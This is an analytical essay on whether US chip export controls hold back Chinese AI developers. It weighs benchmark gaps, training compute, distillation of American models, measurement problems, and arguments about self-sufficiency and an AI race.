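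Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

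Gaps expressed as percentages depend even more on the tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent. In CAISI's results, the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varies widely with the tests included. V4 Pro's average score is 2 percent lower than GPT-5.5's on the three mathematics tests, 17 percent lower on all nine tests, and 44 percent lower on PortBench alone. Both models get nearly every mathematics problem right, so those tests can no longer distinguish them.

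Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. The drop from SWE-bench to PortBench fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests. Cheaper models from any country may fall behind as tasks get harder.

Unreleased models make the American lead larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies test their strongest models internally and sometimes offer them to only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Moonshot, by contrast, published K3.1 Pro's parameters within two weeks of announcing it. For a user in Brazil, the gap may be smaller than it is between laboratories, because that user can choose only among models offered there. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended global access to its Mythos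 and Fable models after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*.

All these tests also measure what a model can do when it has enough chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented H200s, B200s and B300s with the developer's recommended settings. A subscriber in Beijing who has to wait in line, or whose session ends when a quota runs out, gets less from the same model.

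louismegatron argues that a Chinese model can match a better American one by trying a task more than once. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds

1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75 percent

of the time. The cheaper model may still cost less after two attempts. But attempts at the same task are not independent, since a model that lacks a skill will probably fail twice, and somebody has to recognize which attempt worked. The method also doubles the computing power for inference, which Chinese services lack.

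### Computing power and the other possible causes

Shortages of talent or electricity do not explain China's lag well. Feith, who wants stricter controls, says China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources. The House Select Committee on the CCP also ranks China's AI engineers among the best.

The effect of data on the gap is harder to judge. American companies have more paying customers and probably collect more records of agents doing professional work. But a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so developers in China can buy some of the data they lack.

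Money explains much of the gap for Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose revenue is tiny compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It explains less for ByteDance and Alibaba, which were willing to pay triple the former price for H200s and still could not get enough of them. A better agent also brings in more revenue, which pays for developing the next one.

There are strong theoretical reasons to think computing power is the main cause of the gap, but the data are messy. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, several of which are speculative, particularly those for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

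| Model | Release | Training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the computing operations OpenAI used for GPT-4, whose training ended in August 2022. Moonshot was therefore more than three years behind in training compute, but its model was only about eight months behind in ability. Better methods made up most of the difference. Grok 4 took about 120 times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only slightly higher, so a much larger training run does not by itself produce a large lead.

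These figures cover only the final training runs of released models, which account for a minority of research spending. A company with ten times as many chips can test ten times as many ideas, and the table reflects that advantage only indirectly. The company can also serve larger models. One commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* estimated that K3 uses effectively a sixth as many parameters per token as Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, so this is an outsider's guess, but it would fit K3's weaker results on long tasks.

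### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To distill an agent, the developer gives it thousands of tasks, records the agent's tool calls and answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

A weak agent learns nothing through reinforcement learning from tasks it always fails, but it can learn how to do them from a stronger agent's successful sessions. At the API prices used earlier, 100,000 coding sessions of 42 calls each would cost about $82,000. The example cluster of 750 H100s could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on those sessions in about 80 minutes. The developer would still need reinforcement learning afterward, but could start from a much better agent.

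In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's share would be about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A model could learn useful skills from such a collection late in training, but the collection could not replace pretraining.

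On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, and developers everywhere do use it, often to make a small model from their own large one. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. The accusation about fraudulent accounts is more serious than the one about distillation.

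Reuters reported in November that its sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

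Copying the outputs of stronger models seems to be one factor among several. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at school mathematics through reinforcement learning, with no stronger model to copy at that stage. DeepSeek's computing savings from more efficient attention and 8-bit arithmetic did not come from copying outputs either. American officials have an interest in emphasizing copying because they want stricter rules, while Chinese developers have an interest in playing it down because they want credit for their work.

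The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse on hacking tests than on general ones. American models often refuse to write attacks, so there are fewer good examples to collect. K3's smaller size could produce the same pattern.

Distillation can hide the effect of scarce chips on benchmark scores. For the price of API calls, a developer can get part of the benefit of the failed experiments and long training runs that the stronger model's owner paid for. A study based only on test scores would therefore underestimate how much the chip shortage hurts Chinese research. But distillation does little to reduce the computing needed for inference. A distilled model needs as much memory and arithmetic per session as any other model of the same size and design, and if it is a better agent, more people want to use it.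 Chinese companies could therefore come within months of the American frontier on tests and still have to turn away subscribers because they lack the chips to serve them.

### Why there is no clean comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls requires an estimate of how good Chinese models would have been without them. The simplest method, comparing the lag before and after October 2022, mixes the effect of the controls with other causes. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months before the first limits, so the limits cannot have caused the 14-month gap that GPT-4 opened. The lag then shrank while the US tightened the rules, but this doesn't show that the controls helped China, because better methods, rented and smuggled chips, and distillation arrived in the same years.

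A second method is to compare China with a region that could buy chips freely, such as Europe. This comparison can't show what DeepSeek would have done with free access, because companies that have free access differ from one another by as much as China differs from the United States. Taken alone, Mistral's result would suggest that the controls did little harm. In May 2025 the French company's Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's Qwen3, released a week earlier, scored 139. But Meta, an American company with huge numbers of chips, scored only 133 that April with Llama 4 Maverick.

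Comparing Chinese companies with each other is also a poor way to measure the effect of the chip limits. BIS chooses companies for the Entity List partly because they are good at AI, and listed companies could still rent chips. BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025, and 17 months later Z.ai released what CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model in the world.

Spillovers are another problem for any such study. American developers also use the methods DeepSeek publishes for saving computing power, and Chinese developers can distill better models when American companies release them. The controls therefore affect the comparison companies as well as the restricted ones.

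Researchers have had more success measuring the costs to American companies. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Around the announcements, the suppliers lost about 2.5 percent of their market value, or $130 billion in total, relative to what the wider market's movements would predict. They later had lower profits and fewer employees, and did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The study covers export controls in general and ends before the boom in AI chips, so it provides little evidence about the cost to Nvidia.

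The November 2026 rule on rented chips may allow a better test of how chip limits affect models. Moonshot and Tencent reportedly relied on foreign data centers, and other developers may have relied on them less. If the companies that relied on them heavily fall behind the others after February 2027, when the grace period for existing contracts ends, lost computing power would be a likely cause. A researcher would still have to account for the companies' different sizes and any increase in chip imports.

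The evidence so far supports only a rough answer. Chip limits have probably put Chinese developers some months behind on the hardest agent tasks, where large models and extensive reinforcement learning help most. They explain little of the small remaining gap on standard tests.

### Do the controls preserve a growing lead?

Feith calls computing power the likely "decisive factor" because frontier AI depends increasingly on scale. He cites a forecast that Nvidia's best chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, and he treats Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the policy is "biting". In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly expected the most capable AI to need millions of chips, and thought that even a temporary lead could last if AI systems then helped to build better ones.

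Critics can reply that although the chip gap widened after 2023, the models' lag in months has so far stayed about the same or shrunk. Complaints and smuggling show that chips are scarce, but not that the scarcity holds back the models.

However, even if Chinese agents stay the same number of months behind American ones, the gap in what they can do may be growing. METR's original study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and in November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. A model seven months behind the leader could handle tasks half as long as the leader's at the old rate, but only about a quarter as long at the new rate. This assumes that Chinese models improve at the same pace as American ones.

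### Do they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. He argued that the controls gave Chinese rivals customers and a reason to improve. Some evidence supports this. Chang cites a Donghai Securities report that describes new Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters as fully adapted to domestic chips. Developers had little reason to adapt their models this way while they could buy any chips they wanted from Nvidia.

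Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip limits. The House Select Committee on the CCP traces that drive to plans from 2015 and 2017. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If Wei is right, selling China more chips would not make Beijing stop developing its own.

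These examples show that China would have tried to build AI chips without the controls, but they don't show that the controls had no effect on its speed. Probably the limits on finished chips encouraged Chinese designers and programmers, while the limits on chipmaking machines and memory held back the factories. So far the second effect has been larger, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 is only a few percent of American output.

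### Is it a race?

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, accepts that the United States and China are in a real race, but argues that other countries are in a different contest and are mistaken to try to win that race. Almost none of them can control every stage from chips to models, so they have to choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Späth thinks they can get good enough AI without building frontier models, because open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with frontier models within months.

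On this view, a seven-month lag matters much less to Kenya or Austria than to the United States, because a tax office that wants an agent to sort documents can wait seven months for a better one.

This argument depends on a continued supply of open models, as Späth partly recognizes in calling them an equalizer "for now". Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies that are short of chips and have begun to ask large users for a share of revenue. If the controls slow these companies down, or if they stop publishing their models' parameters, other countries will have fewer alternatives to American services. Whether a model is "good enough" also depends on the task. Defensive agents that are six months behind may not be enough to protect a bank if attackers use the newest models.
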